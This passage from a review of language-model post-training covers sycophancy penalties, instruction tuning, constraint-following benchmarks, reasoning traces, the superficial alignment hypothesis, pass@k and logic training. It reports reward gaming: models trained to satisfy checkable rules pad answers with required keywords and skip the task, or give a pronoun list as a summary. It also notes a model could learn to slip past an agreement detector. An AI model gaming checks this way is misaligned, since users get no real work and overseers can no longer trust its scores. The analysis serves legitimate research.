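The researchers proved this but did not test the penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N selection then produced less sycophancy. It is still unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the other benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

The penalty has practical limits too. It lowers sycophancy only to the level of the starting model, so it doesn't remove any that supervised fine-tuning has already taught that model. Developers would have to know which prompts contain a false belief, or they would also penalise agreement with users who are right. They would also need a program that reliably detects agreement, which is difficult because users often only imply their views and a neutral reply can look like a mild endorsement. Training against such a program would tend to exploit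 its mistakes, so a model might learn to endorse a false belief in words that the program misses.

The same construction would work for validity in theory. In the case where validity fell from 30% to 28%, cutting the weight of every invalid answer by about 9% would bring it back to 30%. But developers would first need a way to tell valid answers from invalid ones, and if they had one, they could reward validity directly and aim higher than 30%. Feedback on individual reasoning steps is one attempt to make that distinction.

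## Following instructions about how to reason

A user who wants better reasoning can ask the model to work step by step. The user can also set rules for the form of the final answer, such as a word limit, or of the reasoning, such as writing every step in French. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so it should help with all of these requests. But a program can check the length or language of a text far more easily than it can check whether one step follows from another.

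### Asking for steps

Early instruction-tuning experiments aimed to get models to do new tasks on request. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 existing datasets rewritten as instructions. They tested the resulting model, FLAN, on types of task left out of its training. Without examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Training on the same inputs and outputs without instructions worked much worse.

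FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that amounted to finishing a sentence or paragraph, presumably because a base model needs no instruction to continue a text. Instruction tuning also worsened performance on new tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up a small model's capacity.

In 2022 Google added worked reasoning to a larger mixture of about 1,800 tasks and tuned PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on it to produce Flan-PaLM. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, then tested this method on a much smaller model, a T5 with 3 billion parameters. They tuned it with and without the step-by-step examples and measured the accuracy of its answers. In the table, the first number in each pair is the score with no examples in the prompt, and the second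 is with a few. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks on which the original PaLM did worse than human raters.

| Tuning mixture | Five reasoning datasets, with steps | BIG-Bench Hard, answer only | BIG-Bench Hard, with steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With step-by-step examples | 35.8 / 34.1 | 26.2 / 39.3 | 33.9 / 35.2 |
| Without them | 28.8 / 24.6 | 18.2 / 30.0 | 18.2 / 12.0 |

With a few examples in the prompt, a model whose fine-tuning mixture had no step-by-step examples scored 30.0 on BIG-Bench Hard when it answered directly and 12.0 when it wrote out its steps. Adding step-by-step examples to the mixture reduced this drop to about 4 points. With no examples in the prompt, the model trained on that mixture scored almost 8 points higher when it wrote out its steps.

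The fine-tuning loss may explain this. Training on thousands of short answers makes a short answer the likely continuation of any instruction, so reasoning steps become improbable even when the instruction asks for them. Including even a few tasks with worked solutions in the training data makes steps a normal response to such a request.

The BIG-Bench Hard result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. When Longpre and colleagues removed any one of three other ingredients of the recipe, such as the examples with question and answer swapped, the step-by-step score also fell, to between 13 and 23. A cleaner comparison started from an equally weighted mixture of six data sources. Removing the step-by-step examples lowered the score on the reasoning datasets from 41.4 to 29.1, while removing any other source left it between 38.6 and 43.4.

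Adding many more worked solutions brought smaller gains. The Flan mixture had only nine tasks with worked solutions. *The CoT Collection* (2023) added 1.84 million solutions across 1,060 tasks, which raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard by 4.3 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 2.6 for an 11-billion-parameter one. All these scores measure how often the answer is right. They show that a model trained on worked solutions benefits more from writing out steps, but they don't show whether the steps are valid.

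### Rules for the answer

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether models follow instructions that a short program can check. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints, such as writing at least 400 words or mentioning AI three times. No person or model judges the answers, so the scores avoid the problems of human ratings, but they cover only instructions that a program can check.

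By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. All of IFEval's constraints come from 25 templates, and Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) showed in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to them. They wrote 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to unpublished user requests to make the benchmark IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading models of the time, scored below 50% on it.

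Scores have risen since. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports in its updated results that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, satisfied 92% of the constraints in IFEval and 58% of those in IFBench. Further training on other checkable constraints raised its IFBench score to 73%.

### When reasoning lowers compliance

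Telling a model to think about its instructions before answering can make it follow them less well. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, ran models on IFEval twice, once answering directly and once after an instruction to think step by step about the constraints. Step-by-step thinking lowered compliance for 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%. Every model also did worse with step-by-step thinking on ComplexBench, whose constraints depend on one another.

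The researchers read the cases in which reasoning changed whether a model followed its instructions. Reasoning helped when a rule went against the model's habits. For example, when asked to end a cover letter with an exact phrase containing a phone number, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop after the phrase if it answered directly, but left it out after reasoning about the rule. Reasoning hurt when the model planned the content and forgot a simple rule, or when it broke a rule by adding a helpful explanation or translation.

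Some of the failures come from the scoring. In one example, the user asked for a haiku in Italian with at least four n's and no commas. The model wrote a haiku that met every condition, but the checker recorded a violation because the reasoning before it contained commas. In another, the model had to repeat a request without commas, and the offending comma was in a sentence it had copied from the user. Li and colleagues don't report how common such cases were.

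Li and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. When a model produces a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which governs how much that token contributes to the result. They averaged the weights on the words that stated the constraints, and found that these were usually lower while the model wrote its answer if it had reasoned first. This is partly because the weights add up to one, so a long stretch of reasoning leaves less for the prompt. The drop was also larger on average where reasoning had hurt compliance, which is better evidence of a link, but this is a correlation, and the published measurements come from two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

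Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, studied the same conflict in reasoning models, which developers train to write a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the final answer. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds one to three checkable constraints to each of 420 mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition questions. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, obeyed all the constraints on 50.7% of the problems. The constraints also reduced its correct answers from 71.4% to 64.3%.

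Models rarely both solved a problem and obeyed its constraints. Fu and colleagues take this as further evidence of a trade-off, but it would be rare even if the two were unrelated. One of the small models solved 32% of the problems and complied on 17%, so by chance alone it would do both on only about 5%.

Their training experiments are better evidence. Fine-tuning the base model Qwen2.5-7B on long worked solutions from a stronger model raised its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 13.6% to 23.1% but lowered its compliance on MathIF from 16.0% to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, with a reward for correct answers, gave 28.4% accuracy and 10.5% compliance. When the researchers added a small reward for using the special tokens that separate reasoning from answer, accuracy was 24.8% and compliance was 14.5%, close to the base model's 16.0%.

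Compliance also tended to be lower when the reasoning was longer. This could be because hard problems take longer and leave more room for mistakes, so Fu and colleagues made one small model keep reasoning by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Compliance fell as they inserted more. They suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. To test this, they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, which raised the compliance of Qwen3-32B from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered its correctness from 70.0% to 63.8%. The result fits their explanation, although the repetition may also have helped by emphasising the constraints. Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between length and compliance, perhaps because their prompts were mostly everyday writing tasks, which need less reasoning than competition mathematics.

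More recent results show that the conflict isn't inevitable. Zheng and colleagues measured the share of constraints that each of several models satisfied with reasoning off and on.

| Model | IFEval, reasoning off | IFEval, reasoning on | IFBench, reasoning off | IFBench, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 85% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88% | 87% | 29% | 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 89% | 30% | 37% |
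| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 88% | 92% | 39% | 58% |

Reasoning slightly lowered the Qwen3 models' compliance with the familiar constraints in IFEval but improved the 2026 model's. It improved every model's compliance with the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench. The content of the reasoning also matters. When Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct check its draft against each constraint and revise it, its IFEval score rose from 57.7% to 74.3%, compared with 63.6% without reasoning.

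### Rules for the reasoning

Users may also want to control the reasoning trace, for example to read it in their own language or process it with a program. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Each question came with one of six rules for the trace: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capital letters, or avoid commas.

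On average, the models followed the rules in their reasoning traces 15.6% of the time. When they wrote out their reasoning in the visible response under the same rules, compliance rose to 57.3%. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, followed the rules 25.0% of the time in its traces and 78.7% of the time in its responses.

Even these low figures include some compliance by chance. Kwon and colleagues set the word limit so that about a fifth of the traces from one of the models would meet it without any instruction. Of the 52 prompts that specified a language, 14 specified English, so a model that always reasoned in English would score 27% on that rule. The weakest models scored about that, while DeepSeek-R1 used the right language every time. None of the models produced a trace in JSON or capitals.

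GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, followed the JSON rule in 75% of its visible responses, so inability can't explain all of the failures in reasoning traces. Kwon and colleagues suspect that training is a cause. RLVR typically rewards the final answer, so a trace in lower case gets the same reward as one in capitals, and training doesn't push the model to follow the user's rules there.

Models also complied less on harder questions. Across the five question sources, a model's accuracy and the compliance of its traces had an average correlation of 0.78, and the correlation stayed positive when the researchers adjusted for trace length. But each correlation rests on only five points. Telling a model that its trace had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 percentage points on average, partly because second attempts were often shorter and so met the word limit.

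Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on its own traces after editing them to obey the rules. A program converted text to capitals, removed commas, added disclaimers and wrapped traces in JSON, while GPT-4o translated or shortened others. Training on 238 examples raised compliance from 11% to 27% and lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%. Training on the full set of 953 raised compliance to 44%, but accuracy fell to 68%. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting, because the training questions differed from the test questions.

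Most of these edits don't change the argument. An invalid step is still invalid after a program converts the trace to capitals, so the fine-tuned model learns to present its reasoning differently but not to reason better.

### Compliance without reasoning

If developers reward compliance directly, a model can learn to satisfy the rules and neglect the task. Pyatkin and colleagues used RLVR to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to follow checkable constraints. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, while its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.3 to 83.2. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

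In an extreme example from the paper, the model was asked to find the price cut that would maximise a flower shop's daily profit. The shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every yuan off the price sells another 25 pots. The solution takes only a few lines. With a cut of x yuan, the profit is (40 − x)(20 + 25x), which peaks at 10,404 yuan when x = 19.6. But the prompt also required at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted sections. The model kept repeating the five required words in bold and did not attempt the problem.

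Adding a second reward from a preference-trained reward model brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, but the IFBench score was then only 30. With the extra reward, the model's responses address the task again, but they also reflect any biases the raters had.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar failure when they trained models without letting them reason first. Their training data had checkable constraints in the system prompt, which a developer writes, and the user's request conflicted with them in half the cases. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, scored 33% on IFBench after training with reasoning and about 45% after training without it. But on IHEval, another test of following instructions, the version trained without reasoning did much worse, scoring 39% against the other version's 70% when the system prompt and the user agreed. When asked to shorten a description of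 a science-fiction novel and include at least five pronouns, it replied with "She", "Her", "Their", "It" and "Its" on separate lines.

The researchers call this superficial compliance and suggest that training without reasoning can cause it. Their evidence for this comes from one model, and the three Qwen3 models in the same experiment instead scored lower on IFBench when trained without reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also tested each version the way they had trained it, so it is hard to tell whether the fault came from the training or from answering without reasoning.

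Anyone can see that a list of pronouns isn't a summary. An answer that obeys the rules and contains a bad argument is harder to spot. Suppose a user writes that the alarm sounds whenever the back door is open, and that the alarm is sounding, and asks whether the back door must be open. The user wants exactly three numbered steps in lower case, no commas, "therefore" at the start of the last step, and a final line that is either "yes" or "no". A model answers:

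1. the alarm sounds whenever the back door is open
2. the alarm is sounding now
3. therefore the back door is open

yes

The answer passes every check of its form, but its third step doesn't follow from the first two. Under the first step, an open door sets off the alarm, but something else, such as a broken window, could also set it off. A valid answer could replace the third step with "therefore something has set off the alarm but it may not be the door" and end with "no". It would pass the same checks and earn the same reward, so rewarding compliance doesn't train the model to choose the valid answer over the invalid one.

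An answer key would catch this mistake, but only because the bad step led to a wrong final answer. Asking the model to verify each step may help if it prompts a real check. But a program that looks for evidence of checking will accept the sentence "i have checked every step" whether or not the model found the gap.

A model's failure to follow an instruction about how to reason is also a poor guide to the quality of its reasoning. When Kwon and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to reason in fewer than five words about 10 + 5, it went over the limit and still answered 15. Compliance shows that a model can control certain features of its text while it works on a problem. This is useful because numbered steps in a language the reader knows make it easier to find an invalid step, even if they don't reduce the chance of one.

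## Whether tuning adds reasoning ability or draws it out

A tuned model that solves more problems than its base model may have learned to reason better, or it may only have learned to use an ability it already had. If tuning only draws out existing ability, developers should need only a small set of examples, but no examples, however good, will teach the model what pretraining did not. If tuning can teach new reasoning, the amount and logical quality of the training data matter much more.

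### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) first stated the view that tuning mostly draws ability out, in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa on only 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from online forums and how-to guides, and the researchers wrote most of the other 250.

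On 300 test prompts, people rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, 65% of the time. The model also did better than a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. It could hold a coherent conversation although none of its 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, and adding 30 dialogues greatly improved this ability.

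These results rest on people's preferences, mostly about open-ended requests such as advice and creative writing. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tried the same data on problems with definite answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems and the other solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the other's 0.24%. A preference test can evidently miss a threefold difference in accuracy, so LIMA's win rates are weak evidence about reasoning.

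Some of the gap in accuracy could come from format, since the worked solutions also show what a GSM8K answer should look like. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling through all 7,500. They call the superficial alignment hypothesis an oversimplification at best. But steady improvement fits either view, because more training could also make a model more reliable at something it can already do.

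### How little information is enough

The dispute is partly about words, since "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed measure. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose one. Given a model with weights θ, they define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with the model's help:

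C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can call on a pretrained model. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, but the length of any working program gives an upper limit.

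Three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph of plain text, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. This is probably the best recent evidence that tuning draws ability out, because so few bits can't hold enough information to teach arithmetic. The bit count makes the result look a little stronger than it is. It leaves out standard software libraries, and the programs use the model itself to compress their text, so text that the model already assigns a high probability takes up almost no space.

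This definition also addresses the objection raised by Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program can reach a high score, but the last few points may take far more information. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much larger programs barely improved on that.

Some of the results suggest instead that tuning adds reasoning ability. The best program for the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached 58.4% on GSM8K, whereas the post-trained version reached 82.8%. Either the researchers missed a better program, or post-training added something. The comparison is hard to interpret because the developers had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training.

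The number of bits also doesn't measure their importance. For example, it takes one sentence to state the rule that "if A then B" doesn't let you infer A from B. A model without that rule would make the mistake about the alarm and the back door every time, and teaching it the rule would surely count as improving its reasoning.

Other experiments separate form from content by corrupting the content. Yu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yang and colleagues in which ten worked solutions with corrupted content were enough to improve reasoning scores substantially, though the model can't have learned correct reasoning from them. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on form alone was enough to get a 1-billion-parameter model started, and that reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

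### New combinations of old skills

The best evidence that tuning can add reasoning ability comes from tasks where researchers control what the model has seen. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), each problem is a chain of operations in which the output of one is the input of the next. The training problems all had three operations, and the test problems combined operations in new ways and in chains of other lengths. With fine-tuning alone, accuracy on new combinations was about 5%. Adding reinforcement learning on single operations raised it to 14.8%, and adding reinforcement learning on whole chains raised it to 42.6%. Practice on single operations therefore explains only part of the gain, and the rest seems to come from learning to connect them.

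*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found a similar pattern. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate moving objects, and rewarded it only when a program passed every test. Its success rate jumped about 200 steps into training. Afterwards it solved 60–70% of the problems in several combinations it had not seen in training, such as a box that both rotates and moves. But on problems that called for a new kind of insight, such as finding motions that repeat perfectly, its success rate stayed near zero.

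These results can support either side, depending on how reasoning ability is defined. The training drew on existing ability if reasoning is a stock of basic operations, but taught a new ability if reasoning consists largely in combining them. The second definition seems more useful for logical validity, because a proof is a combination of simple steps and a model that knows every rule can still fail to build one.

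### How many attempts to allow

Which model reasons better can depend on how many attempts each gets, even on the same problems. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems.

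Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 30% of the time. After tuning, it always solves eight of them and never solves the other two.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 80% |
| 4 | 76% | 80% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 80% |

Either model can be called the better reasoner, depending on how it is used. The tuned model is better for a user who asks once and relies on the answer, while the base model is better for a programmer who can test every attempt automatically, because it will eventually solve all ten problems. In this example, tuning hasn't enabled the model to solve any new problems and has left it unable to solve two that it could solve before, but it has more than doubled the number of correct answers a user sees.

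A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Answering yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin gives a pass@20 of 99.9999%, so the measure is useless for questions such as whether an argument is valid, unless someone also checks the reasoning. It works better when a correct answer is hard to guess, such as when the task is to write a program that must pass many tests.

### Base and tuned models compared

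Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, used pass@20 to compare eight base models with their tuned versions. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. The table gives results for six of the eight pairs, with the base model's score first. MATH500 is a set of 500 harder problems, and the researchers graded the answers to it with two different programs.

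| Model (base / tuned) | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | MATH500, standard grader | MATH500, Math-Verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 / 84.8 | 83.3 / 85.8 | 75.0 / 78.0 | 73.8 / 79.0 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 / 72.0 | 93.3 / 90.1 | 72.0 / 86.2 | 70.2 / 81.8 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 / 61.9 | 73.9 / 81.3 | 29.0 / 67.2 | 33.6 / 64.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 / 67.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 | 88.8 / 78.0 | 85.2 / 84.4 |
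| Llama3-70B | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 | 52.6 / 59.8 | 53.2 / 56.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 | 93.8 / 94.2 | 89.0 / 88.6 |

Without examples in the prompt, the tuned Llama3-70B scored 32.67 points below its base model on GSM8K. With eight examples, the scores were 91.5% and 95.4%. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models depend more on particular prompting patterns than on their own reasoning. On MATH500, tuning helped the two 3-billion-parameter models a great deal, and the large models much less or not at all.

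The large gaps are hard to trust because the study sampled the base and tuned models differently. It drew 20 answers from each base model, starting each with a different first token, which made the answers quite different from one another. It also drew 20 answers from each tuned model, but at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at 0.05 a token that is 1.5 times as likely as its rival becomes more than 3,000 times as likely. A tuned model's 20 answers would then be nearly identical, so the study in effect compares the base models' pass@20 with something close to the tuned models' pass@1. In the example with ten problems, that kind of comparison would favour the base model even if tuning had done no harm.

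Tuned models also had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, whereas base models wrote freely and a small separate model extracted the answer. This may explain why, with no examples in the prompt, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B beat the tuned Kimi-K2 by 17 points, even though Kimi-K2 has over a thousand times as many parameters. The smaller model is unlikely to reason better. Eight examples raised Kimi-K2 to 95.8% without any change to its weights, so its lower score without them was not due to a lack of ability.

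Scores also depend on the grader. On MATH500, the tuned version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base model under the standard grader and 0.8 below under Math-Verify. Both graders sometimes reject correct answers. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of 1/4 because of the command used to typeset the fraction, and both rejected "C" where the answer key had the letter in brackets.

Munjal and colleagues also report that base models usually beat tuned ones on MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical calculations. But in the table of results for prompts without examples, the rows for the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B match to two decimal places in six of seven categories. Two different models are unlikely to match that closely by chance. This suggests a copying error, which makes those rows unreliable as evidence.

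The small models' gains on MATH500 are the least affected by these objections, because they appear under both graders and despite sampling that worked against them. For the large models, the results with eight examples suggest that base and tuned versions can solve about the same GSM8K problems, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. The researchers make no causal claim about tuning and leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

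Research on RLVR offers a cleaner contrast because it has compared models under the same prompts and sampling settings. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RLVR models led at pass@1 but that their starting models overtook them when k, the number of attempts per problem, reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Lucky guesses explain little of this, since the base model produced a fully correct derivation for 24 of 25 very hard GSM8K questions that it had answered correctly at least once. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable within its existing range, whereas fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning can extend that range. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct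 Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replied that an attempt should count only if its reasoning is also correct, and argued that RLVR does promote correct reasoning on that measure. Later work found that the total number of problems solved can hide gains on individual problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the base model had failed in all its attempts became solvable during training while others dropped out. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while pass@1 kept improving. But ordinary RLVR has nothing to reinforce on a problem that the model never solves, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on such problems needs some external structure before rewards can help. RLVR can therefore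 add some ability, but it mostly makes existing ability more reliable.

### Training on logic

If tuning can teach valid reasoning, examples chosen for their logic should teach it best. Code is one candidate, because a program has to be consistent to run. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tuned six base models on sets of about 10,000 conversations in which none, half or all concerned code. Compared with conversations without code, the best mixture raised average accuracy on twelve reasoning tasks by 1.5 points (Llama 3 8B) to 10.3 points (Mistral 7B). In two larger Llama models, over 80% of the answers that code training had corrected were in ordinary prose rather than code. The gains were clearest on mechanical tasks such as joining the last letters of several names, but code training did less well than general conversation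 on arithmetic word problems.

Zhang and colleagues describe the training as eliciting ability, and suggest that the models gained different amounts because their pretraining differed. That is plausible, but an experiment that compares only two kinds of tuning data can't show whether the training elicited the ability or taught it.

A more direct approach is to generate the logic by program. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, start from the fact that human writing contains many fallacies and biases, so pretraining offers few clean examples of deduction. Their program builds proofs of up to eight steps from about 50 rules and turns them into English. Two features of the data bear directly on validity:

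- The facts are invented. The rule "F, and if F then G, so G" holds whatever F and G are, but a model that saw it only in true sentences about the Earth could learn a rule about the Earth. The program therefore fills the sentences at random from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words.
- Some premises fall short. From F and "if F and G, then H", nothing follows about H. In preliminary experiments models often concluded H anyway, so the data include many near misses of this kind.

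Training on generated proofs about invented facts improved Llama 3.1 70B by up to 30 points on logic benchmarks and up to 10 on mathematics and coding benchmarks. If valid deduction had already been fully available in the model after pretraining on more than 15 trillion tokens, the proofs should have helped less. Morishita and colleagues also had to use a method that prevents forgetting, since invented facts can displace real ones.

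The style of the proofs matters too. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on the same logic problems with solutions in four styles. One style used ordinary language. The other three used logical symbols: one defined every symbol first, one included only the facts needed for the proof, and one had no definitions. The training problems came from FLD (an earlier set of generated proofs) and ProntoQA (another logic benchmark). The training data did not include Multi-LogiEval. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last three columns count solutions in which every step is valid, contributes to a later step, and applies a single rule, respectively.

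| Training | Correct, FLD | Correct, Multi-LogiEval | All valid | All relevant | All single-rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, examples in the prompt | 41.0 | 59.4 | 4.5 | 17.4 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary language | 67.5 | 71.3 | 40.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Symbols, defined | 63.2 | 59.7 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Symbols, needed facts only | 66.7 | 50.8 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| Symbols, not defined | 52.8 | 53.9 | 33.7 | 10.2 | 25.1 |

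Training in ordinary language gave the most correct answers and, for Llama, the most fully valid solutions, but it also produced many unnecessary steps. For the other model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, training in defined symbols gave more fully valid solutions than training in ordinary language (35.3% vs. 27.6%). The training that is best for correct answers may therefore not be best for valid steps.

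Both models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures what logic training adds to instruction tuning. Putting examples in the prompt achieved part of the gain without logic training. Llama scored 40.5% on Multi-LogiEval with neither examples nor logic training. Examples raised that score by about 19 points, compared with 31 for training in ordinary language. On FLD, examples added only 9 points, compared with 36 for training.

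The rise in fully valid solutions from 4.5% to 40.9% is the most direct evidence so far that fine-tuning can improve validity itself, but some of the rise probably reflects how the solutions are written. A step counts as valid only if the facts it cites are enough to prove its conclusion, so correct reasoning fails if the model leaves out a premise. DeepSeek-R1 answered 77.3% of the FLD problems correctly with examples in the prompt, but only 13.1% of its solutions had all valid steps. Unless R1 guesses remarkably well, the test penalises its way of writing. The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, was right about more than 98% of individual steps, but even a 2% error rate would affect about 18% of ten-step solutions if the errors were independent.

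Zhou, Ye and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to identify which candidate next steps the facts supported. After the models were trained in ordinary language, the classifier's score rose from 32.0 to 51.5 for Llama but only from 43.3 to 44.3 for Qwen, perhaps because Qwen could already track which steps followed. The same training data may therefore add an ability to one model while only drawing out what another already has.

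A better score on a logic test can also come from a change in how a model interprets a word. In logic, "some" means at least one and possibly all, but in conversation it usually suggests "not all". Given that all the nurses in a hospital have had the flu vaccine, a model with the logical reading will accept that some of them have had it, while one with the conversational reading may not. A logic test would mark the second model wrong, although it may reason just as well under its own reading of "some". *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that the base version of OLMo-3 preferred the conversational reading on 75.6% of items, and that fine-tuning on reasoning traces lowered this to 39.7%. In Tülu 3, preference tuning lowered the rate from 46.2% to 14.1%. In one model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, however, it rose from 41.0% to 85.9%.

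## Coherence within an answer and between answers

People expect answers to be coherent even when they are not proofs, but problems can arise within a sentence, across paragraphs, or between answers. Suppose a user asks how to look after a cactus. "Water it once a month, so it comes from Mexico" is incoherent because the second clause does not follow from the first. An answer that recommends a sunny windowsill in its first paragraph and warns against direct sunlight in its last contradicts itself, though it may read smoothly. If the model recommends monthly watering today and daily watering tomorrow, the two answers are inconsistent, though each may be coherent on its own.

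Each of these failures needs its own test. Researchers study the links between neighbouring clauses by looking at how a model continues a sentence, or by shuffling the sentences of a text and checking whether a reward model scores it lower. They study whole answers mostly with human ratings. They study consistency by asking a question many times, or in several versions, and looking for contradictions.

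### Ratings of whole answers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Labellers scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage (how much of the important information they included), accuracy (whether the post supported their statements), coherence (how easy they were to read on their own) and overall quality. The RLHF models beat the supervised fine-tuned ones on all four scales. At 6.7 billion parameters, 45% of the RLHF model's summaries got a perfect overall score, compared with 20% of the supervised one's.

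The largest gain was in coverage, partly because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries. Coherence had little room to improve, since all the models scored highly on it. In a second test, on news articles, even base models with only a few example summaries in the prompt scored highly on coherence.

Coherence in these ratings means little more than readability. The labelling instructions in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023), which cover the same qualities, define a coherent summary as one that is easy to understand and free of English errors. They don't mention contradictions between its parts. This omission hardly matters in a two-sentence summary, but a long answer can be easy to read and still contradict itself.

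Two readable summaries can also differ in ways that a coherence score doesn't capture. In one case, a woman had written that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary stated that she doubted whether to try on dresses at all, which she hadn't said. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Labellers preferred the inaccurate summary by four votes to three.

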